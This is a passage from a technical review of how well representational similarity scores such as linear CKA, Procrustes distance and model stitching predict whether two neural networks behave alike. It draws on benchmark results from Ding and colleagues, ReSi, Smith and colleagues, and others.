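The paper also corrects a bias that comes from searching for the best-matching layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 possible pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores tends to be high partly by luck. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the best score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. The correction applies the same shuffle to every layer, repeats the whole search, and compares the original best score with the best scores from the shuffled data. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the highest does not remove the bias.

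These corrections can change a study's conclusions. Earlier research had found that vision and language models become more similar as they become more capable. The paper repeated that comparison with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. That measure's chance score is only about 0.01 (10/1,023), whatever the width of the layers.

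Ordinary shuffling assumes that the inputs are independent. If a sample contains ten photographs of each object, or many passages from each document, the shuffles have to keep those groups together. Even a valid shuffle only tests whether two models are related at all. Most image models probably respond to photographs in somewhat related ways, so a score above the shuffled range is very weak evidence that two of them behave alike.

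### Inputs that hide a difference

More inputs of the same kind will not help if those inputs cannot reveal how the models differ. Suppose one model has a single hidden unit that responds to the shape of a fruit, and another has a single unit that responds to its colour. With one unit each, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the units, so it can change with the photographs even though the models stay the same. If half of the photographs show yellow bananas and the rest show red strawberries, shape and colour always go together and CKA is 1. If 5% of each fruit have the other's colour, the correlation is 0.9 and CKA is 0.81. If all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, CKA is 0.

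In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call a high score that arises in this way a mimic effect, and a change in score due only to the choice of inputs a modulation effect. They simulated two systems, one representing objects by the distance between their features and the other by the angle between them. On a dataset of birds and bicycles, objects whose features were far apart also had a large angle between them, and the two systems' geometries were highly correlated. On a dataset of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle did not match, and the correlation was low.

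In a simulation, researchers know which features each system uses. Photographs have many features that vary together, and Dujmović and colleagues warn that standard corrections may not be enough when nobody knows which features matter. They also report the same effects in recordings from monkey and human brains.

The categories in the inputs often affect the score. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mixes models' agreement on the categories with their agreement on the individual images within each category. When the images cover many categories, agreement on the categories dominates the score. Since any competent classifier separates dogs from cars, CKA then largely measures whether both models are good at the task.

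A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two models separate ten categories along the same nine directions, each with a variance of 10. The differences within categories occupy another 90 directions, each with a variance of 1, and are unrelated between the models. Each kind of variation makes up half of the total variance. But linear CKA squares the variances, so even with unlimited inputs it is

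(9 × 10²) / (9 × 10² + 90 × 1²) = 900/990 = 0.91.

If all the inputs come from one category, the true CKA is zero.

In *Dogs aren't Cars*, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA scores. The paper attributes this to the fact that these models can represent little beyond the categories. Differences between architectures became visible when the images showed only dog breeds. Someone replacing a model that distinguishes dog breeds should therefore compare it with the new model on images of dogs, even though a broader set of images would probably give a higher score.

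### Do scores carry over to other inputs?

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether similarity results from one dataset hold for others, using 64 vision models and 23 datasets. They calculated linear CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another.

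How well the pattern of similarities carried over from one dataset to another depended mostly on how the models had been trained. It carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and less consistently among models trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture and model size seemed to matter little. Pairs with a very high or very low average CKA also varied less across datasets than pairs in the middle. This is somewhat reassuring for near-copies, which should score close to 1, but scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary.

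Smaller changes to the inputs may have little effect on rankings. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) used CKA to compare image models with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Changing how object names mapped to image categories, or which images represented each category, altered the scores slightly but did not change the models' ranking. Ciernik and colleagues cite work by Brown and colleagues in which a subset of the data gave different similarities from the full dataset but the same ranking.

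Stable rankings are useful for choosing the closest of several candidates, but less so for deciding whether one candidate is close enough, because every score can fall on a new dataset without changing the order. A cut-off that works on one set of inputs may therefore be wrong for another.

There is less evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Ciernik and colleagues cite a finding by Baek and colleagues that pairs of image classifiers that agree more often than other pairs on ordinary images also tend to do so on images from a different distribution. This finding concerns the order of the pairs, not how often they agree. Internal scores may also not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. For example, if a unit responds only to night-time images and all the comparison images show daytime scenes, its column is constant and centring turns it into zeros. The unit then has no effect on any of the scores,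 even if it determines how the model handles night-time images.

### Tokens and very large activations in language models

Researchers often average a language model's activations over all the tokens in a text, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* does, but this can hide differences between models. Suppose a unit's activation has one part that depends on the whole text, which both models share, and another that varies from token to token and is unrelated between the models. If each part has a variance of 1, the correlation at a single token is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25. Averaging over 100 independent tokens reduces the variance of the second part to 0.01, so the correlation rises to 0.99 and CKA to 0.98.

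A high score for activations averaged over a text may show only that both models encode the text's topic or language. A language model predicts the next token from the activations at the current position, not from an average, so comparing activations at individual positions is a better test of whether two models will write the same text. Each token can be a separate row, but 100,000 tokens from 1,000 texts are not 100,000 independent inputs, so any shuffling should keep each text's tokens together.

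Some language models also have a few units with far larger activations than the rest. Suppose two models share one unit with a variance of 10,000, while their other 4,095 units each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA is

10,000² / (10,000² + 4,095) = 0.99996.

Debiasing doesn't change this result, because the error doesn't come from a small sample. Calibration doesn't help either. The participation ratio is only about 2, so shuffled inputs give a score near zero and the calibrated score stays close to 1. The score can also be far too low. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplicating units can push linear CKA all the way towards zero even when two models represent the same function.

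Rescaling every unit to the same variance before calculating CKA makes the score depend on how each model divides its activity among its units, so rotating a model's activations can change it. Calculating the score with and without the highest-variance units is a simple way to check whether they determine it.

### Inputs that nobody samples

Suppose a candidate behaves differently from the reference on 1 input in 10,000. The probability that a random input misses every such case is 0.9999, so the probability that 10,000 independent inputs all miss is

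0.9999¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

A test of that size would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the difference. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 inputs, or about three million if the difference affects only one input in a million.

These numbers are the same for comparing outputs and comparing activations, because neither method covers inputs that nobody runs. The activations may also differ slightly on ordinary inputs, which could be a clue, but harmless changes such as compression cause small differences too.

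Even when the sample includes one of these inputs, an internal score may hardly change. Suppose the candidate's activations match the reference's on 9,999 inputs, and on the last one they are unrelated but of normal size. That input affects only about 2 in 10,000 entries of the Gram matrix, so linear CKA is still about 0.9998. Only an extreme outlier would lower it much. Comparing the two models' answers on each input would identify the one where they changed, and so would comparing their activations on each input, provided that the models' units correspond.

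## How well do the scores track behaviour in experiments?

Constructed examples prove that a similarity score can mislead in both directions, but they don't show how often this happens in networks people actually train. To find out, researchers collect many models, measure how differently they behave, and check whether the similarity scores differ accordingly. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) introduced the method that later benchmarks have built on in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They judge a measure like a diagnostic test, by its sensitivity (whether it responds to changes that affect behaviour) and its specificity (whether it ignores changes that don't). Low sensitivity leads to false acceptances, and low specificity leads to false rejections.

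### Two tests on BERT

Ding and colleagues began with BERT, an older language model that turns text into activations that other programs can use. Its base version has 12 layers of 768 units each.

The specificity test compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The same layer in two such models was expected to look similar. PWCCA, however, placed layer 7 of one model closer to every other layer of its own network than to layer 7 of the second model. Linear CKA did better, placing the first model's layer 7 closer to the second model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

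To test sensitivity, they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. After each deletion they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the remaining activations whether a film review was positive. The probe was right 80% of the time before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure counted as detecting the damage once it put the damaged layer further from the original than two models trained with different random seeds usually are from each other.

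| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until only about 23 of the 768 directions remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This fits the theory, since linear CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions. But the detection threshold required a large drop in CKA. Someone checking an altered copy could treat a much smaller drop as a warning, because an unaltered copy would score exactly 1.

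### Correlating scores with differences in accuracy

Both tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter, and the first intuition is partly wrong, because models with different seeds can behave differently. Ding and colleagues therefore used measured behaviour instead. They chose the representation with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, A. For every other representation B, they calculated its difference in accuracy from A, |f(A) − f(B)|, and its representational distance from A, d(A, B). They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if both lists put the representations in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

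| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe on question-answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted directions | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
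| BERT: both training seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: both training seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image networks: seed and layer | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image networks: seed and layer | Probe on house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Image networks: seed | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no results for the image networks because their layers had more units than there were inputs. No measure is best in every row, though Procrustes distance is usually close to the best.

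Scores correlated most strongly with behaviour when experiments compared drastically different representations, such as an early layer and a late one, or an intact layer and one with nearly all its directions deleted. Two finished models seldom differ that much. The correlations were much lower when models differed only in their training seeds.

The most encouraging of those results comes from a test of whether models rely on word overlap. Other researchers had fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT (trained it further) 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but some answered yes whenever the second sentence repeated words from the first. They would say that "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer". Accuracy on sentence pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer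 ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues calculated the similarity scores from ordinary sentences only, and the scores still correlated with accuracy on these pairs.

This supports the idea that activations can help predict behaviour on untested inputs. It does not show that they predict it better than outputs do, because the output probabilities on the same ordinary sentences might have predicted the failures equally well. The correlation also depended on the layer. For linear CKA, it was 0.66 at layer 7 but only 0.19 at layer 12, the last layer. PWCCA still had a correlation of 0.57 at layer 12.

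The scores barely predicted robustness in image networks. Ding and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and tested them on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same kinds of photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as blur or fog. The correlation between a network's distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy, averaged over layers, was at most 0.17 for any corruption. For altered contrast, the correlation for Procrustes distance was −0.23, so networks closer to the reference by this measure tended to differ more from it in accuracy.

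Ding and colleagues suggest that the weak results on antonyms, numbers and corrupted photographs may partly reflect smaller differences in accuracy between the models. Their test is also limited by its use of accuracy as the ground truth, because a measure scores worse for detecting that two equally accurate models give different answers.

### ReSi: two kinds of ground truth

The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, is much broader, applying 24 measures to 14 architectures on seven datasets (three of graphs, two of text and two of images). A graph model classifies items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. In all but one test, ReSi compares only the last hidden layer, whose contents can be inferred most directly from the model's predictions.

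Two of the six tests in Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark use what they call grounding by prediction. For each dataset, they train ten models that differ only in their random seeds. The first test correlates similarity scores with differences in accuracy, as Ding and colleagues did. The second correlates them with differences in individual outputs, measured by the disagreement rate and by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The drawback is that a difference in outputs may come from the readout rather than from the representations.

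The other four tests use grounding by design. Here the researchers build models that ought to differ and check whether a measure can tell them apart:

- **Label randomisation.** Some groups of models learn from correct labels, and others from labels that are partly or entirely random.
- **Shortcuts.** The training data contain an artificial clue that gives away the label always, sometimes or no more often than chance.
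- **Augmentation.** Groups train on data with different amounts of artificial variation.
- **Layer order.** Within one network, layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

In the first three, two models from the same group should score higher than two models from different groups. The result is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair scores higher than every mixed pair. Random scores would give an area roughly equal to the share of pairs that belong to the same group. With five models in each group, that share is 0.17 for five groups and 0.44 for two.

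Grounding by design shows whether a score reflects the models' training, which is not quite the same as their behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues used the models' performance to check that training had the intended effect, but acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns.

### Which measures do well where?

The table gives some of the ReSi results for grounding by prediction. The graph model is GraphSAGE, the language model is BERT classifying film reviews, and the vision model is ResNet18, a convolutional network. Jaccard similarity finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each model and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. A positive correlation means pairs of models with higher similarity scores tended to behave more alike.

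| Measure | Accuracy: graph | Accuracy: language | Accuracy: vision | JSD: graph | JSD: language | JSD: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| SVCCA | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
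| Linear regression | 0.17 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Best of all 24 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Most measures correlate better with differences in outputs than with differences in accuracy, at least for the graph and language models. But even the best of the 24 measures reaches a correlation of only 0.45 to 0.63, and a different measure is best in each domain. For BERT, PWCCA's correlation has the wrong sign, as pairs with higher scores tended to have less similar outputs. The statistical significance of these results is also uncertain, because the 45 pairs come from ten models and each model appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

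Grounding by design gives much higher scores for the vision model than for BERT:

| Measure | Labels: BERT | Labels: ResNet18 | Shortcuts: BERT | Shortcuts: ResNet18 | Augmentation: BERT | Augmentation: ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| RSA | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
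| PWCCA | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| SVCCA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Linear regression | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Linear CKA perfectly separated the ResNet18 models by whether they had learned to use a shortcut, but its correlation with differences in outputs among ordinary ResNet18 models was only 0.30. A score that reliably detects a different training recipe may therefore be a poor predictor of how much two models from the same recipe disagree. Linear CKA was far worse at detecting the shortcut in BERT.

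No measure performs best throughout the benchmark. Across all the tests, linear CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity does best for vision, and neighbour-based measures also do well for graphs. Rescaled Procrustes distance always ranks in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA, both popular, do not stand out. When matching outputs matters most, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision, RSA for graphs and distance correlation for language. Distance correlation resembles CKA but is computed from the distances between inputs.

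Small choices in how the activations are prepared can matter as much as the choice of measure. For GraphSAGE, Procrustes distance correlated with JSD at 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it. For BERT with randomised labels, however, leaving out the rescaling raised the score from 0.49 to 0.86, so the overall size of the activations must have carried useful information there.

ReSi includes one large language model, SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned it to classify sentences, so the results may not carry over to models that write long answers.

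### Image models and their mistakes

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) report much stronger correlations. They compared 19 image models on 20 datasets, including drawings, silhouettes and other altered versions of familiar categories, as well as new tasks such as recognising flowers. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear readout on the activations, mostly from the layer before the output. They then compared the readouts' answers in several ways, such as by which images each model got wrong and which classes it confused.

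For each dataset, they calculated the similarity of every pair of models, once from representations and once from behaviour, and correlated the two sets of values.

| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The behavioural measures also correlated more strongly with each other (0.85 on average) than the representational measures did (0.58). This makes behaviour a fairly stable standard for judging the scores.

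However, much of the success of Procrustes distance and CKA may come from separating trained models from untrained ones, which is an easy distinction. Some of the 19 models were untrained, and Bo and colleagues measured how well each score separated them from the trained ones. They used d′, the gap between the average scores of two groups of pairs divided by the groups' typical spread. d′ was 3.73 for Procrustes distance, but 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear regression. Regression did badly because it is so flexible that a trained network's activations can predict an untrained network's quite well.

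The difference between trained and untrained models can by itself produce a high correlation between representational and behavioural similarity. Suppose 15 of the 19 models are trained and 4 are not, which gives 60 mixed pairs and 111 pairs in which both models are trained or both are untrained. Suppose also that both similarities average one unit higher for the unmixed pairs and otherwise vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation is then 0.72, even though the representational score contains no information about which trained models behave alike.

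Bo and colleagues tested mainly coarse distinctions and left finer ones, such as different starting weights, to future work. ReSi tested one of those finer distinctions by comparing models that differ only in seed, and found much weaker correlations. The two studies also define behaviour differently, since Bo and colleagues gave every model a new readout instead of using its own.

### When the reference is fully known

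Researchers never know exactly how similar two large trained networks are. *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons* (Grant, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a small, fully known network as the reference. The paper calls this network the teacher and compares it with student networks that learn the same task or a different one.

They first studied linear networks, whose training they can calculate exactly. They trained four networks on the same task until all four produced the same outputs on the training data. How similar the networks' similarity matrices were depended on the size of their random starting weights. Braun and colleagues' theory had not specified which of the possible solutions training would find, and in these networks the starting weights determined it.

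The opposite error occurred with wide networks trained on two different tasks. Their similarity matrices differed, as they should, when the starting weights were small, but looked alike when the starting weights were large, even though the networks computed different functions. This happened because training barely changes the hidden layer of a wide network with large starting weights, so the layer remains close to a random mixture of the inputs. Such a mixture roughly preserves how similar the inputs are to each other, so both matrices mostly describe the inputs.

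The same problems arose in non-linear networks. Grant and colleagues trained pairs of networks on XOR, a task in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks gave the same answers, but their RSA score varied with the width of the layer and the size of the starting weights. In another simulation, student networks matched their teacher network on the training data but made different numbers of errors on new data, depending on their starting weights. Some differences in representation may therefore reflect differences in behaviour that appear only on new data.

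Grant and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a similarity score without knowing such training details and the purpose of the comparison. Someone who receives a candidate model from an outside supplier will often not know the training details.

### Similarity between language models that interact

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) studied much larger language models and asked instead whether models with similar representations cooperate better. They used 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which form 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. Their similarity score was linear CKA on the last token of each text, averaged over all combinations of layers. Because that average includes layers at different depths, even identical models score below 1. Scores ranged from 0.11, for two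 models of different sizes from the same family, to 0.92, for a model paired with itself.

Each pair of models played four games that reward cooperation. In one, one model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. In another, both models decide how much money to put into a shared pot that grows by 30% each round. The table shows the estimated improvement if CKA rose from 0 to 1. The ranges cover four sets of comparison texts.

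| Game | Estimated improvement |
|---|---|
| Guessing a partner's word | 58–88% |
| Contributing to a shared pot | 30–35% |
| Dividing a dollar | 14–30% |
| Guessing two-thirds of the average number | 3–5% |

The real pairs did not span the full CKA range from 0 to 1. Word guessing improved by 66% between the lowest and highest scores observed on general text. More similar pairs also produced less varied creative writing. When each pair wrote ten haiku, the number of distinct ideas fell by an estimated 3.4 as CKA rose from 0 to 1, while writing quality showed no clear trend.

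These estimates account for differences in how well the models play. The effects also remained statistically significant after Potter and colleagues controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, split text into tokens in the same way or had similar sizes. Similarity in the early layers was the best predictor, perhaps because it reflects a shared understanding of words.

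CKA therefore carries some information about how large language models behave, but two models can cooperate well without producing matching outputs. In the shared-pot game, CKA still predicted earnings after Potter and colleagues controlled for the gap between the players' contributions. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, the gap between the players' numbers predicted the result, and CKA no longer did once they controlled for that gap. Judging whether a candidate can replace a reference requires knowing how far their outputs differ, and a positive effect on cooperation doesn't show that CKA predicts those differences.

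### What a correlation says about a single pair

Most of these studies report correlations across many pairs, but a user has to decide whether one candidate matches the reference. A rank correlation, like the stable rankings across datasets, depends only on the order of the scores, so a user can't determine the threshold from it.

Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, a measure puts two randomly chosen candidates in the right order with probability (1 + τ)/2. For linear CKA across BERT's layers, with film reviews as the task, τ is 0.73 and the probability is 87%. For PWCCA and the sentences with misleading word overlap, τ is 0.41 and the probability is 71%. For Procrustes distance and corrupted photographs, τ is 0.04 and the probability is 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

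A similarity score can correlate strongly with behaviour and still have many exceptions. Yellapragada's (2020) master's thesis, *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, compared networks of seven architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The rank correlation between linear CKA and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) of the networks' outputs was −0.75, so more similar representations usually meant more similar outputs. But many pairs had the same CKA and clearly different JSD, or the same JSD and clearly different CKA.

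Suppose that similarity scores and output similarity are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.75. A user wants the 10% of candidates whose outputs are closest to the reference model's, and accepts the 10% with the highest scores. About half of the accepted candidates would be false acceptances. With a correlation of 0.90, about three in ten still would be.

Extreme exceptions are also possible even when scores correlate with behaviour. Yellapragada trained two classifiers on real photographs of cats and dogs, using the same frozen network for both but swapping the labels for one. Linear CKA between their shared features was 0.99, but the rank correlation between their outputs was −0.95 because, as in the earlier example, their readouts differed.

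The relationship between scores and outputs can also change between settings. Yellapragada trained agents to cross grids of various sizes and plotted the JSD of their chosen actions against CKA. The two were related in every setting, but the slope of the best-fitting line ranged from 0.21 to 0.93. A drop of 0.1 in CKA corresponded to an increase in JSD of about 0.02 in one setting and 0.09 in another. A CKA threshold that works for one task could therefore be several times too strict or too lenient for another.

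A correlation depends on how much the models in a study differ. Its square is the share of the variance in scores that goes with behaviour, and the rest is noise. If the correlation is 0.90, the variance that goes with behaviour is 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3 times the noise variance. If the noise stays the same but the models differ only a fifth as much in behaviour, that ratio falls by a factor of 25, to 0.17, and the correlation becomes √(0.17/1.17), or about 0.38. A measure that correlates strongly with behaviour across a mixture of trained and untrained networks may therefore be unreliable for detecting small differences between nearly identical ones. Likewise, a weak correlation among networks that differ only in their seeds does not show that the measure would miss a large difference.

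## Is it a stricter test to connect one model's layers to the other's?

Stitching feeds the candidate model's activations into the reference model's later layers and checks whether those layers still perform their task. No similarity formula tests this. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. It detects some mismatches between models with high similarity scores, but the usual version also accepts models that have almost nothing in common.

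### How to stitch two models

1. Choose a layer in each model. Keep the candidate's layers up to that point and the reference's layers after it.
2. Freeze all their weights.
3. Put a small connector between the two parts. It is usually a linear map with constants added. In a convolutional network, it mixes the channels in the same way at every position.
4. Train the connector and nothing else.
5. Compare the joined model's accuracy on test data with the reference's own accuracy.

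The connector has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself.

This procedure seems to answer the complaint that geometry ignores how a network uses its activations. It handles three earlier examples correctly where linear CKA misleads:

| Candidate | Linear CKA | Best joined model |
|---|---|---|
| First unit stretched threefold | 0.78 | Same outputs as the reference, because the connector can divide that unit by three |
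| Deciding unit dead | 0.99995 | Agrees with the reference on only half of the inputs |
| Strong but unused unit, unrelated to the reference's | 0.0001 | Same outputs as the reference, whose readout ignores that unit |

However, stitching doesn't test the candidate's own readout. In the earlier example where only the readouts differed, joining the candidate's early layers to the reference's readout recreates the reference. Stitching therefore shows a perfect match, although the two models give different outputs for half of the inputs.

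### What the connector learns to reproduce

For a given input, let c be the candidate's activations, r the reference's activations and y the right answer. Let T be the connector and h the reference's readout. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) explains that researchers have trained connectors towards several targets.

| Target | Training minimises the average of |
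|---|---|
| The right answers | cross-entropy between h(T(c)) and y |
| The reference's outputs | cross-entropy between h(T(c)) and h(r) |
| The reference's activations (direct matching) | ‖T(c) − r‖ |

Cross-entropy is a loss that is large when a model gives the target answer a low probability. Training the connector on the right answers constrains it least, since the joined model can even be right where the reference is wrong. Using the reference's outputs as targets also trains the connector to reproduce the reference's mistakes, but still allows any activations that lead to those outputs.

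Direct matching is stricter because the connector must reproduce the activations themselves. It amounts to the linear regression measure described earlier, with the connector's output then passed through the reference's readout. It needs no labels, and least squares can find the connector without gradual training.

### Models that stitch without resembling each other

Most stitching studies have trained the connector on the right answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether this method can detect that two models rely on different information. They gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, with a different colour for each digit, so that a model could identify the digit from either shape or colour alone.

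Smith and colleagues trained one model on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape. They trained another to classify the background colour while the digits varied at random, and a third to classify the colour of plain images with no digits. They then stitched each model to the shape model, using images in which digit and colour always matched. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of networks, with the connector placed early in the network.

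| Other model | Its own accuracy | Its early layers with the shape model's later layers | The shape model's early layers with its later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape model itself | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour model, random digits | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour model, no digits | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Every joined model did at least as well as the model that supplied its later layers, so these pairs all count as matches under stitching. The shape model improved when stitched to itself, so the connector does more than translate between representations. A joined model's higher accuracy is also weak evidence that one representation is better than another, because by that reasoning the colour model trained without digits would be both better and worse than the shape model.

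A colour model might still pass on some information about shape, because nothing in its training forces it to discard that information. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images, showed plain colours to a colour model, and connected it to a model that had learned only grey digits. The joined model assigned colours to their digits with 100% accuracy, wherever the researchers placed the connector. The digit model's accuracy on its own task was 99.0%.

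They then replaced the early layers with random vectors, drawing one for each of the ten classes and making thousands of noisy copies of each. A connector could feed these vectors into the shape model without any loss of accuracy.

The effect also appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. With 1,000 clusters of noise, the joined model reached 100% accuracy at the three latest connection points, while the network's accuracy on real photographs was 76%. Smith and colleagues also connected the ImageNet network's early layers to a model that identifies birds from pictures of their songs. They paired ten classes of photographs with ten bird species. With the connector just before the final layer, the joined model was right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the birdsong model on its own task.

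Some combinations failed. Feeding the noise into the ImageNet network's earliest layers gave accuracy below 5%. A network trained to ignore texture also failed to stitch into the ordinary ImageNet network, with accuracy of at most 49%.

### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these connections worked largely because the activations formed well-separated clusters, one for each class. Some algebra shows why this can be sufficient just before the final layer. Suppose the incoming activations form ten tight clusters with centres c₁ to c₁₀. Let t₁ to t₁₀ be activations that the receiving readout confidently assigns to classes 1 to 10. The connector needs a matrix M for which

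Mcₖ = tₖ for every class k.

Such a matrix exists whenever the centres are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Ten random vectors in a layer of 512 units are almost always linearly independent. The equations don't depend on what produced the clusters, so the same result holds for photographs, colours and noise.

The connector can also reassign the classes by pairing the centres with the targets in a different order. Smith and colleagues did this by stitching a digit model to itself and shifting the labels, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. When stitched at the later layers, the joined model was as accurate on the shifted labels as the original model was on the true ones.

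The matrix also moves the points around each centre, so the method fails once the clusters overlap too much. When Smith and colleagues raised the noise level from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy for one digit model fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, below the original model's 98%.

Any two competent classifiers are likely to cluster inputs by class in their late layers, so a successful stitch between those layers shows little more than that both models can do the task, which their accuracies already show. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a connector that would have worked.

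### Does direct matching solve the problem?

Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that the fault comes from training the connector on the right answers. They tested whether stitching rates a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network, and whether it matches corresponding layers in two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They ran both tests on ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

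| Method | Same layer, one ResNet-18 | Corresponding layer, two ResNet-18s | Corresponding layer, two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector trained on right answers | 64% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by closeness of fit | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When the connector was trained on the right answers, a layer of the transformer scored as most similar to itself only 24% of the time. In one ResNet-18, feeding the last block's activations back in after the first block barely reduced accuracy, although the two blocks have very different functions.

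This seems to happen because these connectors produce activations that the receiving layers never normally encounter but that still lead to the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise unusual activations, and in most cases these could tell the connector's activations from normal ones almost perfectly. When direct matching reported high similarity, the activations it produced looked normal.

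Direct matching also did well in tests modelled on those of Ding and colleagues. Its rank correlations with differences in probe accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.99 for linear CKA. This makes it a better measure than stitching on labels, but it doesn't solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. If both models form one cluster per class, a linear map can move the candidate's clusters onto the reference's, whatever information each model used to form them. In later experiments by Athanasiadis and colleagues, direct matching gave high similarity scores between the deep layers of an ordinary image classifier and those of one that relied on an artificial clue.

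### Why both directions are needed

A successful stitch from the candidate to the reference shows that the candidate's activations contain enough information for the reference's readout. It does not show the reverse. Almudévar and Ortega, who also proved that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, express this in terms of usable information, meaning information that a limited set of readouts and connectors can extract. For a connector trained on the right answers,

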